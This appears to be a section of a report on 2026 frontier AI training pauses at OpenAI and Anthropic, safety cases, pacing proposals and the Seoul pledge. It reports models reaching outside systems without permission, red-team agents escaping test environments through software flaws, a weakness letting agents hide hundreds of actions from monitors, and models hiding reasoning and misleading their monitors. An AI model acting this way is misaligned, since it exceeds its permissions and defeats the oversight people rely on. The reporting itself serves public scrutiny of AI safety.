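The longest stops in training during 2026 happened instead because models had reached outside systems without permission during testing or training. Between July and September, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed such incidents and paused some of their work.

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks) on its latest models intended for release. It then delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. These stops overlapped with the restrictions on Astra, and OpenAI announced them together, so outsiders can't say exactly how much of the summer's delay came from the threshold and how much from the incident. The two-week pause clearly followed the incident, and the rules that took effect on 7 August clearly followed the finding about Astra, but OpenAI gave both reasons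 for delaying the largest run.

A second, wider pause began on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped using them with tools inside the company. A research model caused this pause, not GPT-6.1 Astra. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its own test environments. They succeeded in ways nobody had foreseen, using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and services that staff had misconfigured. OpenAI fixed these problems and cut its training systems off from the internet.

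A month before the September incident, OpenAI had published a rule that staff are supposed to pause an activity if its monitoring raises a highest-priority alarm and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Mint reports that the monitors raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later. Either the alarm was not of the highest priority, or staff took much longer than the rule allows.

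OpenAI decided when it was safe to resume training. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the two groups had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

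Less is known about Anthropic's pauses. The company delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. In November, it voluntarily paused the release of advanced models.

These pauses count against the strongest version of the critics' prediction, that no company would stop work on a frontier model while its rivals continued. OpenAI stopped twice in three months and wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. But each time the company knew what it had to repair, and the repairs took days or weeks. The pauses therefore did not test the critics' doubt that a company would stop when it knew of no repair.

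### OpenAI's unfinished rules

OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August. Most of the framework dates from 2023, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) points out. As recently as May, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it had called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. No replacement had appeared by mid-November, and OpenAI was still rating GPT-6.2 on the old scale.

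Parts of the new approach are public. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before its public release.

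Requiring a company to have a convincing safety case before it continues developing a model could fix a weakness in the Seoul pledge, which lets the company continue as long as it says it is still trying to mitigate the risk. Under this requirement, the company would have to stop whenever it lacked a convincing case, and nobody would have to prove that the risk cannot be mitigated.

How much it repairs depends on details OpenAI has not settled. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted they could not yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models by staff or the public. The November post fills part of that gap, but it says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, with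 oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI has not yet published the framework that would turn these practices into rules.

### Calls for a common pace

Companies that doubted they could slow down alone began to ask for a joint arrangement. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). His proposal was milder than Anthropic's Seoul pledge, but it would apply all the time and not only when mitigations fail.

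Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea, but others rejected it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, dismissed warnings of extinction as "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, who until recently advised President Trump on AI, thought the companies should manage the risks themselves. Trump called the fear that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax".

On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Its reported terms include internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. None of these would require a company to stop developing or releasing a dangerous model, though an auditor with enough access could check whether a company had followed its own rules for when to stop.

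A proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is closer to the Seoul pledge. On 22 November he called for "common limits" on model capabilities, which developers would exceed only as far as they could understand how their models behave. Pachocki's limits would be the same for every company, unlike the thresholds in the Seoul text, so no company could set itself a lenient one. Altman hoped the field could agree on them, but Inc. Russia reported that the industry had no binding agreement.

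### No declared case of a risk beyond mitigation

Two days after Pachocki's essay, Axios published interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Some described unreleased models that were difficult or at times impossible to control in tests, and that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some staff wanted new training to stop, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Business Today reported that others thought the companies could still fix the problems.

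If the pessimists are right, this is the situation that the Seoul pledge was written for. One option under discussion, keeping the strongest models inside the companies, would satisfy a ban on public deployment but not a ban on development. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that a model does not become safe just because only the company's own staff can use it, and that Anthropic might accept a cost to itself in order to go slower or hold back. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither company said that it had a model whose risks it could not mitigate.

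By late November 2026, no signatory was known to have declared that a model's risks could not be mitigated and abandoned it for that reason. Anthropic told investors that month that it had met its own threshold for automated research, but this statement concerned a capability, not a failure of its safeguards. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public, but described it as a model that needed more time.

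A company could have abandoned a model as too dangerous without the public knowing. Developers train many models that they never announce, and a manager can end a project without publishing a reason. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments agreed to be transparent about how they implement them, but did not specifically agree to report when they stop developing a model. Outsiders would probably learn of it only from staff, as they did in November.
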